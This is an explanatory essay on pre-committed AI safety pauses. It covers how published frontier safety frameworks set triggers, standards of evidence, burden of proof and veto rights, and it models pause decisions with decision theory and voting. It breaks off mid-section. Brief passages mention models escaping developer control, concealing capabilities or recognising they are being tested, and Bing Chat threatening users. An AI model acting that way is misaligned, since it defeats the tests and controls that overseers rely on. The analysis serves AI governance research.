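# When to trigger a pre-committed AI safety pause: standards of evidence and veto power

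## What a pre-committed pause is and what it has to specify

A pre-committed pause is a promise or rule that a company or government adopts in advance to stop work on an AI model if a stated condition holds. The work may be training (the long computation that produces the model), use of the model inside the company, or release to the public. The concern is severe dangers, such as that a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, run large cyberattacks, or escape its developers' control. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, had published safety policies for their most advanced models by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, did much to shape these policies.

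### Why decide in advance

If a company waits for an alarming test result before deciding whether to pause, it will decide after it has paid for the training, with a launch date near and competitors not far behind. The evidence is seldom clear enough to settle the matter against those interests. A high score on a test of weapons knowledge may mean that the model could guide a novice, or only that it memorised similar questions, while a low score may mean that it lacks the ability or that the testers prompted it badly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of advance commitments, describes both difficulties in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. Even if nobody lies, the company may go ahead with the launch because its staff question bad results harder than good ones. Writing the rule before the results come in leaves less room for this, because its drafters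 do not yet know which results they will want to explain away.

Something close to this may have happened at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and report that a draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final policy, published in August, no longer contained them. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 had exceeded them or because it concluded that it had set them badly.

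Advance commitment also serves people outside the company. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) expresses the hope that a published policy will be "a strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger. A competitor that expects others to stop at the same point gives up less by stopping there itself, and regulators and employees can compare what a company does with what it promised. A company that knows which safeguards it will need can also hire people to build them.

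A pause specified in advance may depend on a bad test, which could halt a harmless model or let a dangerous one through. Karnofsky concedes that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and METR worried about tests that "constantly sound false alarms". This is a stronger reason to revise commitments openly as the tests improve than to have none, because a company that waited to decide until a danger arose would have to rely on the same tests.

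### From responsible scaling to if-then commitments

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company highlighted its promise to pause scaling (the building of ever more capable models), or to delay release, whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general definition a week later, with five components: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. The limits were observations which would indicate that further scaling "is (or strongly might be) unsafe". "Is unsafe" and "strongly might be unsafe" are different standards of evidence, and much of the later dispute is about the gap between them. METR recommended the scheme both to people who feared catastrophe, because scaling would halt if dangerous abilities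 appeared, and to people who thought that fear premature, because scaling could continue until then.

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which allows further work "only if they assess" that the remaining risk is low enough, so the companies make that judgment themselves.

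Karnofsky's primer followed in September 2024 and set out the general form, which it calls an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or development until they are. In his example, the capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests that "substantial" mean more than 10 percent. A developer whose model reaches the tripwire may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may keep it at all only if terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it.

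### The five parts of a commitment

The if-then formula still leaves a good deal open. A commitment that is to hold against a developer's wishes on the day needs five parts:

- a trigger, the condition that sets the pause off;
- a standard of evidence, which fixes how probable the danger must be before the trigger counts as met;
- a burden of proof, which fixes who loses if the evidence is inconclusive;
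- decision rights, which fix who can order the halt and who can overrule it;
- a resumption condition, which fixes what someone must show, and to whom, before work restarts.

An invented clause has room for them all:

> The company will halt training and release of any model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Specific, checkable signs of that ability are enough to require a halt. If tests are missing or incomplete, the company will assume the model has this ability. The head of safety orders the halt, and the chief executive may not overrule it. Work restarts when an outside laboratory has tried for thirty days to extract such guidance and has told the board that it failed.

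If the promise refers to "any dangerous model" instead of the biological weapon, nobody can tell when the company must halt. Without the sentence about signs, the chief executive can agree that the results are worrying but refuse to halt because nothing has been proved. Without the sentence about missing tests, the company can avoid a halt by not running the test. If the promise doesn't say who decides, the company can go ahead with a launch the day after the head of safety recommends a halt, without breaking the promise. If it doesn't set a condition for resuming, the company can halt for an afternoon and claim to have kept it.

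### How strong the evidence has to be

Disputes about AI pauses loosely borrow their standards of evidence from the law. Lawyers commonly attach rough probabilities to these standards, but the figures vary by author, and courts have mostly declined to adopt any number for criminal cases. The table applies each standard to a model that has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, based on the available evidence.

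| Standard | What someone must show | Customary legal figure | At a 30 percent chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of danger | Danger, with near certainty | About 90 to 95 percent or more, for "beyond reasonable doubt" | Work continues |
| Preponderance of evidence | That danger is more likely than not | Anything above 50 percent | Work continues |
| Credible indications | Specific, checkable signs of danger | None settled; roughly 20 to 50 percent for the nearest relatives, "reasonable suspicion" and "probable cause" | Work stops, if specific signs lie behind the estimate |
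| Rule-out standard | That the model is not dangerous | None; the developer carries the burden | Work stops |

These probabilities are easy to confuse with the ones in a trigger's definition. The 10 percent in Karnofsky's example describes the danger, namely the would-be attacker's chance of success with the model's help. A company has to decide separately how sure it must be that a given model gives an attacker that chance, and it could adopt his tripwire and still demand near certainty before acting on it.

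Under the rule-out standard, the developer must treat a model as dangerous unless it can show that it is not. This standard differs most clearly from credible indications when there is no evidence. If nobody has tested a model, work stops under the rule-out standard but continues under credible indications, because nobody has found signs of danger. Published policies have taken both positions, sometimes through the choice of a word or two. In the texts that METR compares, Amazon's policy requires safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so an unclear result favours release. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, called for tests of whether a model's abilities fell "sufficiently far below" the thresholds, so an unclear result favoured stricter protection. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, chose a middle position. If its first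 tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability, it tests more closely but does not yet halt.

Taken literally, the rule-out standard would always require a pause. Karnofsky thinks it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely, since better prompting, further training or new tools may later draw out abilities that the testers missed. Stelling and colleagues add that a model might conceal what it can do. A workable standard therefore needs a tolerance, meaning a small remaining probability of danger that the developer may accept. The phrase "sufficiently far below" allows for a tolerance but doesn't give a number.

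Test results also become less conclusive as models improve. Most tests are deliberately easier than the task that people fear, because nobody can run a trial in which novices make and release a real pathogen. A model that fails an easy biology test very likely cannot coach someone through making a weapon, but a pass shows little about whether it can. Easy tests can therefore meet the developer's burden of proof only while models are weak. Once its models begin to pass, a developer must either run slow and expensive trials or accept the consequences of not knowing. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, in which the safeguards are required once tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it has reached it.

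The best standard of evidence depends on how harmful it would be to pause when the model was safe enough (a false pause) and to continue when it was not (a missed danger).

### What sets a pause off, and what stops

Most company policies use a capability threshold, a defined level of dangerous ability at which specified measures are required. An estimated-risk trigger combines the probability and severity of a harm, so it accounts for who has access to the model and what safeguards are in place. An incident trigger responds to an event that has already happened, such as the theft of a model. A computing-power trigger is based on the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can know before training begins but which is only a rough indicator of danger. In the policies that METR compares, computing power mostly helps decide when to test. For instance, version 2.2 of Anthropic's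 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the resources behind a model.

A halt also has to stop the activity that creates the risk. Stopping release keeps a model from the public, but it doesn't prevent someone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, from the company's servers. Under G42's policy, the company restricts deployment if it cannot reach the required protection against misuse, and pauses further development if it cannot reach the required security. Internal use falls between deployment and development and is easy to overlook, but a model may already be writing code and running experiments for its developer before release. METR said in 2023 that a developer unable to prevent misuse of a model for bioweapons should not deploy it even internally, yet METR's later comparison has headings for halting deployment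 and halting development and no separate heading for internal use.

### Two powers called a veto

In decisions about a pause, "veto" can mean two opposite powers. The power to stop lets one party halt work on its own, while the power to block a stop lets one party prevent or end a halt that others want. If a head of safety and a chief executive must both agree before a model is released, either can stop the release. If they must both agree before the company pauses, either can block the pause, and the head of safety can't start one alone. A call to give the safety team, the board or the government a veto therefore means little unless it specifies whether work continues or stops when the parties disagree. That rule determines whether the group will tend to pause unnecessarily or fail to pause when it should.

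A single sentence in a policy can confer both the power to stop work and the power to block a stop. Under OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, the board "may reverse a decision" of the company's leadership, so it could reverse either a launch or a halt.

### What the published frameworks promised

METR counted nine of the twelve policies as containing conditions for halting deployment and eight as containing conditions for halting development. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Only Cohere had neither. The clauses METR quotes vary widely in how much they specify.

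| Company | What sets the halt off | What stops | What ends it, in the same clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (v2.2, since replaced) | A model in training matches one whose required security is not yet in place | Training | The security standard is in place and sufficient |
| OpenAI | A "Critical" capability, with no safeguards yet specified for it | Further development | OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
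| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Development | Meta has identified adequate mitigations |
| Microsoft | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk" |
| Amazon | A critical capability that safeguards do not adequately contain | Deployment | Further safeguards are in place |
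| Magic | The model passes a set score on a coding benchmark before tests for dangerous abilities exist | Development | The tests are ready |
| NVIDIA | "When necessary" | Development | Nothing stated |

Magic, a small developer of coding models, had the trigger that was easiest to check, a score of 50 percent on a public benchmark. It was also the only company to promise to halt if it lacked tests, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. Most of the other clauses require a halt only if the danger is present and the company also finds that its own safeguards fall short, so a company that is satisfied with its safeguards never has to pause. None of the clauses states how probable the danger must be.

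METR recorded whether a policy contained a halting condition. Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, graded how firm and complete each policy was, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The best score for having a clear policy of putting development on hold when safeguards fall short was 50 percent, which means that important gaps remain. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI reached that score. OpenAI promised to halt further development but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic was firm about training but vaguer about deployment. Meta's policy uses the word "uniquely", which makes the halt depend on what other tools already allow, so a rival's dangerous release could make the condition for stopping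 Meta's own model harder to meet. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The other eight companies mostly scored 25 percent or less.

These grades measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. The reviewers call their criteria aspirational, and SaferAI had helped to write G42's policy, though G42 is not among the four leaders on halting. Ten of the twelve companies scored 50 percent or more for having a defined procedure for go or no-go decisions, but the companies left out the standard of evidence that would decide them. None expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without saying what chance of it would be too high.

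On decision rights, the reviewers found it unclear, for most companies, who held the final decision or a veto. Google DeepMind's framework became less clear over time. Version 2.0 named three internal councils with a part in governance, and version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". A company that makes a voluntary promise can also rewrite it, and none of the five parts can prevent this by itself. The reviewers said Google DeepMind and xAI both loosened commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic, which removed its unilateral pause in February 2026, explained its reasons at length.

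## How the standard of proof and the voting rule decide which mistakes are made

The published clauses don't specify how probable the danger must be before work stops, but one can calculate that threshold from how much harm a false pause and a missed danger would each do. A rule about how many people must agree to a halt also sets a threshold, usually implicitly.

### The probability at which a pause is worth its cost

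Suppose a developer puts the probability that its new model is dangerous at p. If it continues and the model is dangerous, the result is a loss of size L that a pause would have averted. If it pauses and the model was safe enough, it has wasted C, which includes lost revenue and the benefits that users receive late. The expected cost of continuing is therefore pL, and the expected cost of pausing is (1 − p)C. Pausing is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

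> p > C / (C + L)

When the two mistakes are equally bad (L = C), the threshold is 0.5, which is the preponderance of evidence standard. It falls to 0.1 if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false pause (L = 9C) and to 0.01 if it is ninety-nine times as bad (L = 99C). The threshold depends only on this ratio, so setting it doesn't require an absolute estimate of how bad either mistake is.

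The same formula explains why criminal courts require much stronger evidence. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is 10/11, or about 0.91. The same threshold would be justified for a pause only if an unnecessary delay were ten times as bad as the disaster. The analogy with a criminal trial is therefore not a good reason to demand proof of danger, though there may be other reasons.

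The developer would bear most of C, and other people would bear most of L. A company that would lose about as much from a disaster as from a pause has a threshold of about 0.5. If the loss to everyone is 99C, the public's threshold is 0.01. For any probability between the two, the company and the public want opposite decisions, even if they agree about the evidence. Better tests can't settle that disagreement, so it matters who sets the standard and who applies it.

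### A pause that rivals do not join

If competitors go on to release equally dangerous models, a pause averts only a fraction r of the loss L, and the threshold for pausing becomes C / (C + rL). With L = 9C and r = 0.2, the threshold rises from 10 percent to about 36 percent. A developer facing a 30 percent chance of danger should then continue, but should pause if its rivals would also pause.

This version may still make a weak pause look too attractive, because it counts the cost of the pause only when the model was safe. If pausing costs C whether or not the model is safe, the threshold is C / (rL). This raises the threshold only from 0.10 to 0.11 when r is 1, but from 0.36 to 0.56 when r is 0.2.

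The value of r depends on the danger. If the danger is that thieves will steal a model's weights or that the model will escape its developer's control, stopping work on that model can remove most of the risk. If the danger is that novices will get help with a biological weapon, and a rival already offers a model that gives the same help, one company's pause may achieve very little. A clause that excuses a developer when rivals continue, such as the one Anthropic adopted in 2026, rests on the assumption that r is low. In the worst case, the pause lets a less careful developer take the lead and r is negative, so no probability of danger is high enough to justify pausing alone.

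Rivals may also respond to the pause, so r isn't fixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose whether to race towards superintelligent AI or pause. For each state, it calculates how harmful a loss of control would have to be for pausing to be the best response to a rival that also pauses. If the harm would be very great, both states pause. At some lower levels of harm, both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will exploit its restraint. In that situation, a pause is worth much more to a state that trusts its rival to stop.

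How long a developer can wait before pausing also matters. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) analyses a developer that promises both to keep risk below a ceiling and to finish by a deadline, so any pause must fit within its lead over competitors. Safety research during the pause reduces the hazard, but the developer must still go through the postponed stages of development. The pause must therefore begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling and last long enough to make those stages safe. In one worked case, even an immediate pause would need 35.5 months of research, but the developer's lead allows only 12. Stronger evidence of danger would not make that pause sufficient. The model also compares how much protection the research would provide at each permissible start date, and the earliest date isn't always the best.

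### How many reviewers must agree

A developer rarely has an agreed probability to compare with a threshold. More often, several people have reviewed the test results and disagree. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before five independent reviewers examine it. Each reviewer calls for a stop with probability 0.7 if the model is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe. The table shows how the panel performs under each voting rule and the expected loss from its mistakes, in multiples of C.

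| Calls needed for a stop | Stops if dangerous | Stops if safe | Cost at L = 9C | Cost at L = 99C | Cost at L = 999C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.8% | 41.0% | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Two | 96.9% | 8.1% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 3.1 |
| Three | 83.7% | 0.9% | 0.15 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Four | 52.8% | 0.05% | 0.43 | 4.7 | 47 |
| All five | 16.8% | 0.001% | 0.75 | 8.2 | 83 |

Under the two-of-five rule with L = 9C, for example, missed dangers contribute 0.1 × 0.031 × 9C and false pauses contribute 0.9 × 0.081 × C, for a total of about 0.10C.

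Letting two of five reviewers trigger a pause does the least harm overall when a missed danger is 9 times as bad as a false pause (L = 9C) and, narrowly, when it is 99 times as bad (L = 99C). Above about L = 104C, including at L = 999C, any single reviewer should be able to stop the work. Requiring a majority of three is best only if a missed danger is less than about five times as bad as a false pause. Requiring all five to agree would be best only if a false pause were roughly ninety times as bad as a missed danger.

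Each of these rules implies a standard of evidence. A call for a stop multiplies the odds of danger by seven (0.7 / 0.1), and a reviewer who sees no reason to stop divides them by three (0.9 / 0.3). If exactly one of the five calls for a stop, the chance of danger falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent, because the other four saw no reason to stop. With two calls it is 17 percent, with three 81 percent, and with four 99 percent. For this panel, requiring two calls comes close to the credible indications standard, requiring three satisfies the preponderance of evidence standard, and requiring four amounts to requiring proof of danger. A company that promises to act on credible indications, but lets its safety committee halt work only by majority vote, may be applying a much stricter standard than the one it announced.

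### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The way a company arranges its approvals can have the same effect as a formal vote. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy any one person's approval is enough. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy but also rejects more good ones.

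A company can be a hierarchy for launching models and a polyarchy for stopping them, or the reverse. Suppose that an evaluation lead, a head of safety and a chief executive are each as reliable as the reviewers in the example and judge independently. If a launch needs all three signatures, any one of them can stop it, and together they stop 97 percent of dangerous models and 27 percent of safe ones. If a recommendation to stop must instead pass from the evaluation lead to the head of safety and then to the chief executive, and any one of them can reject it, they stop only 34 percent of dangerous models and 0.1 percent of safe ones.

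Most committees fall between these extremes, and Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, derived a condition for the best number of votes to require. Applied to the five reviewers, with the stop as the project under consideration, it tells the company to require the smallest number of calls, k, for which:

> (1/9) × 7ᵏ × (1/3)⁵⁻ᵏ > C / L

Here 1/9 is the odds that the model is dangerous before anyone reviews it. For k = 1 the left side is about 0.0096, so a single call is enough once L exceeds 104C, which is consistent with the table.

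The condition also implies that the right rule depends on which mistakes a panel's reviewers tend to make. If they almost never raise false alarms, one alarm should be enough, but the company can safely require more of them to agree if they almost never overlook a real danger. Sah and Stiglitz also found that a larger committee should require more votes, though the increase should be smaller than the number of members added. If the company in the example doubles its panel to ten but still stops on two calls, false pauses rise from 8 to 26 percent. At L = 9C it should require four calls out of ten, which would catch 99 percent of dangerous models and stop about 1 percent of safe ones. Each extra review takes time and money, so the company can't keep enlarging the panel until the mistakes disappear.

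*The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on these models, found that a pure hierarchy or a pure polyarchy is usually not the best arrangement. That is some reason to doubt both a rule that lets any one person stop a launch and a rule that lets any one person prevent a pause. But these models mostly hold each person's error rates fixed, which Sah and Stiglitz recognise as a simplification. A reviewer who can halt an expensive training run alone may hesitate more than one casting the second of two necessary votes.

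### The unilateralist's curse

That reviewer has good reason to hesitate, even if all the reviewers care only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people, any of whom can take an action alone. Each estimates the action's value with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. The person with the highest estimate decides for everyone, and that estimate is likely to be too high. If each person has a probability e of mistaking a harmful action for a beneficial one, the probability that at least one of N people takes it is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

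In the paper's main example, people's errors in judging the action follow a bell curve. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, a single person would take it 16 percent of the time, but at least one of five people would take it about 58 percent of the time, even though nobody in the model is reckless or biased. One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and had not, and the rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

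The curse applies to vetoes too, because one person may be able to block something that everyone else supports. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed" and give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. For AI models, the effect depends on which veto people hold. If several people can each order a stop, they will tend to cause too many false pauses. The five reviewers, for example, stop 41 percent of safe models when any one of them can do so. Too many dangers will tend to be missed if several people can each block a stop. If several companies can each build a dangerous model, the most optimistic one may release it after all the others have decided not to.

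People can compensate by asking what they would believe if everyone else disagreed with them, since only then does their decision matter. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a person should act only if their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two people, and at least 1 when there are four. A reviewer who can stop a model alone should likewise consider that the others had the same chance to object and did not. This advice is hard to follow exactly, and it could be dangerous if the others had not really looked.

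A simpler remedy is to vote and accept the result. In simulations of the curse with five people, majority voting performed almost as well as perfect knowledge. This is compatible with the two-of-five rule because the two groups of voters answer different questions. In the simulations, people vote on whether an action would do more good than harm, so their votes already reflect the size of the possible loss. The five reviewers only report whether the model looks dangerous, so the voting rule has to account for the loss. If a company asks its reviewers whether a pause would be worthwhile, and then lets any two of them impose one because a disaster would be so harmful, it counts that harm twice.

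Who gets to vote also affects the result. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a vote among those able to take an action may leave out people who chose not to develop that ability because they thought the action harmful. A vote among the leading AI developers would have this problem. Bostrom and colleagues also cite a case in which scientists stopped first and agreed on rules later. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists adopted a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the research.

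One objection to deferring to the group is that it would have silenced people who were right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. One reply is that people may remember successful dissent more easily than failed dissent, and that a vote including people outside the government might have supported Ellsberg. That is fair, but an employee worried about a model can seldom hold a vote among outsiders. A company could instead allow one person to impose a short halt and require several to extend it, so that a lone dissenter can force a review without deciding its outcome.

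### Why unanimity can fail

Requiring all five reviewers to agree appears to eliminate almost all false pauses, at least if each reviewer votes according to their own evidence. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed that rational jurors may have reason not to vote this way. Under a unanimity rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted to convict. In that case the defendant is probably guilty, so a juror whose own evidence points to innocence may vote to convict anyway. If every juror reasons like this, a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence of guilt than it seems.

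The same reasoning applies to the five reviewers. Suppose that L = 9C and that one of them has found nothing wrong. Her vote matters only if the other four have called for a stop. If they voted honestly, the chance of danger would be 99 percent even though she found nothing, so she should call for a stop too. But the others can reason the same way, so their calls are weaker evidence than honest votes would be. In equilibrium, a reviewer who found nothing still calls for a stop about 64 percent of the time. At that rate, four calls from the others put the chance of danger, as she sees it, at exactly the 10 percent threshold, so she has no reason to prefer either vote.

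The panel then stops 57 percent of dangerous models and 14 percent of safe ones. The two-of-five rule does better on both counts, stopping 97 percent of dangerous models and 8 percent of safe ones. It also gives reviewers no reason to misreport. A reviewer's vote is decisive only when exactly one of the other four is worried. If that reviewer has found nothing, the chance of danger is about 1 percent, so it makes sense to vote against a pause. If the reviewer has found something, two of the five are worried and the chance is 17 percent, so it makes sense to vote for one.

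*Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on this result, notes that requiring more votes can increase the chance of convicting an innocent person, and that under unanimity this chance never falls to zero, however large the jury. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people in a similar situation, with majority or unanimity rules and with or without discussion before the vote. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The groups' decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did. The experiment therefore gives a reason to distrust the 0.001 percent in the table, but it doesn't show that unanimity always does worse than a lower requirement.

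### When reviewers share evidence or biases

These figures apply only if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If all five read the same test report and draw the same conclusion, they are in effect one reviewer. The panel then catches 70 percent of dangerous models and stops 10 percent of safe ones whatever the voting rule, and at L = 9C the expected cost is 0.36C instead of 0.10C.

A less extreme overlap can still change which rule is best. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten looks safe to the whole panel, perhaps because it can tell that it is being tested, and that each reviewer calls for a stop on such a model with probability 0.1. If the reviewers' errors were independent, a clean result from all five would reduce the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 0.05 percent. With the shared blind spot, the chance falls only to 1.1 percent, about twenty-five times as high.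 At L = 99C, the expected cost rises to 0.97C for the any-one rule and 1.26C for two-of-five, so the any-one rule now does better. Pausing without consulting the reviewers has a lower expected cost than either, at 0.90C. Adding reviewers who rely on the same tests won't help much, but adding an outside team with different tests might.

Shared errors can also cause false pauses, for example if a faulty test gives everyone the same alarming result. In that case, even a unanimous vote to pause is weaker evidence than it appears in the table.

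Pressure on the reviewers is harder to detect. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, standard theories of collective verdicts assume that judges' evidence is independent and their votes are informative, so more votes to convict always mean stronger evidence of guilt. If someone may have captured the court, a unanimous verdict can be the least trustworthy one, because honest agreement and capture look almost the same. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rule was to acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. In an AI company, the pressure is more likely to favour a launch, so a unanimous clearance is the result to worry about. If five reviewers all report to an executive whose bonus depends on the release, one objection may be more informative than four approvals.

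### Whether anyone can estimate p and L

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject putting a probability on the risk from AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities) because there is no past data to calibrate it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as part of a broader group who want strong evidence before governments commit to restrictive policies. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, entering a guess for p into a formula makes the guess look more reliable than it is.

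The numbers in the example are sensitive to the starting probability. If it is 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the point at which any one reviewer should be able to stop a model moves from L = 104C to about L = 1,146C. But a developer that refuses to estimate anything still has to decide whether to continue. If it thinks a disaster would be ninety-nine times as bad as a delay and that a pause would prevent it, continuing makes sense only if the chance of danger is below 1 percent. If the developer writes these estimates down, other people can at least dispute them.

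Even very rough estimates can also support a decision. With a starting probability of 10 percent, two of five is the best rule for any L between about 5C and 104C, so two people whose estimates of the loss differ by a factor of twenty could agree on it. A trigger can also refer to something narrower than AGI risk that testers can collect data on, such as whether a model can guide a novice through a particular procedure. They can measure how often reviewers raise false alarms by giving them models known to be harmless. The damage that would follow if the model had the ability remains much harder to estimate.

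### When the possible loss is enormous

If L is a million times C, the formula implies that the company should pause when the chance of danger is only one in a million. Nobody could show that an advanced model is safer than that. In the five-reviewer example, once L exceeds about 2,187C, the company should pause even if every reviewer finds nothing, so the panel becomes pointless. Critics can reasonably object that this method would justify stopping almost any technology for which someone can describe a catastrophe.

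C grows too, which is part of the answer. A week's delay loses little, but an indefinite halt gives up everything the model might have done, including medical research that could save lives. If the possible loss is human extinction, though, L may still be far larger than C. A low r also raises the threshold, but not by enough if L has no upper limit.

Requiring specific, checkable signs of danger is a more practical defence. It guards against error and manipulation, but it doesn't follow from the formula, which gives a one-in-a-thousand probability the same weight whether it comes from a test result or from somebody's imagination. If a frightening enough story could halt work, a competitor could stop a rival by telling one, and a company that had halted could never show that the story was false. A test can be repeated, which may show that the first result was wrong.

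A short halt also requires less evidence than a long one. Suppose L = 9C, but the company only needs to stop for a further test. If that halt costs a tenth of C and the test would catch 70 percent of dangerous models, the threshold falls from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent, ignoring the test's false alarms. A company could therefore stop briefly on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to stay stopped. This works only if the test result can change the decision.

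### The evidence dilemma

Demanding better evidence is also risky, because a dangerous ability may appear before anyone can demonstrate it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

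*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but that waiting for conclusive evidence is not a viable option for severe harms. It proposes preparing for some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would cause them. According to the paper, this should leave enough time for countermeasures, provided that safety research speeds up alongside the rest of AI development.

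Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and a good record can create false confidence. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it was destroyed in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of being lost on each flight would have a 39 percent chance of completing nine flights in a row.

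Their opponents include Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that evidence of the risks should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it, for example by requiring tests, documentation or incident reports. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not necessarily a decisive one. For process rules, they think it is a reason to act sooner, since these rules produce the missing evidence and place a relatively small burden on developers.

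A pause is among the most substantive kinds of rule, so the argument against waiting for proof supports mandatory testing more directly than it supports halting a model on weak evidence. But the argument does bear on the burden of proof. If a company must stop only when someone has shown that its model is dangerous, it has less reason to look for the danger, and even less reason to record it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about creating such records, because an engineer's email about a design fault may later help the other side in court. A very low standard could have a similar effect, since managers who know that a single memo raising concerns will stop a launch may discourage people from writing one.

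## Safeguards triggered without proof of danger in 2025

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each treated a model as if it had reached a danger threshold, although neither company had shown that it had. Google announced that one of its models was getting close to one. All three companies responded by adding safeguards or hurrying to finish them, and none halted a model. These decisions are still relevant to pauses because, under an if-then commitment, the finding that requires a safeguard also requires a halt if the safeguard isn't ready.

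### From a missing safeguard to a halt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect. The policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier Anthropic model had run under the baseline, ASL-2. The policy required ASL-3 for any model that could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its example of a basic background was an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

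To keep a model under ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach this threshold, even with improvements that a moderately resourced outsider could make. Anthropic had to map the most serious ways an attacker might use the model, test whether it had the necessary skills, try hard to draw those skills out with its safety training removed, and forecast what further training would add. If Anthropic couldn't show this, under the rule-out standard it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

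A halt lay several steps further on:

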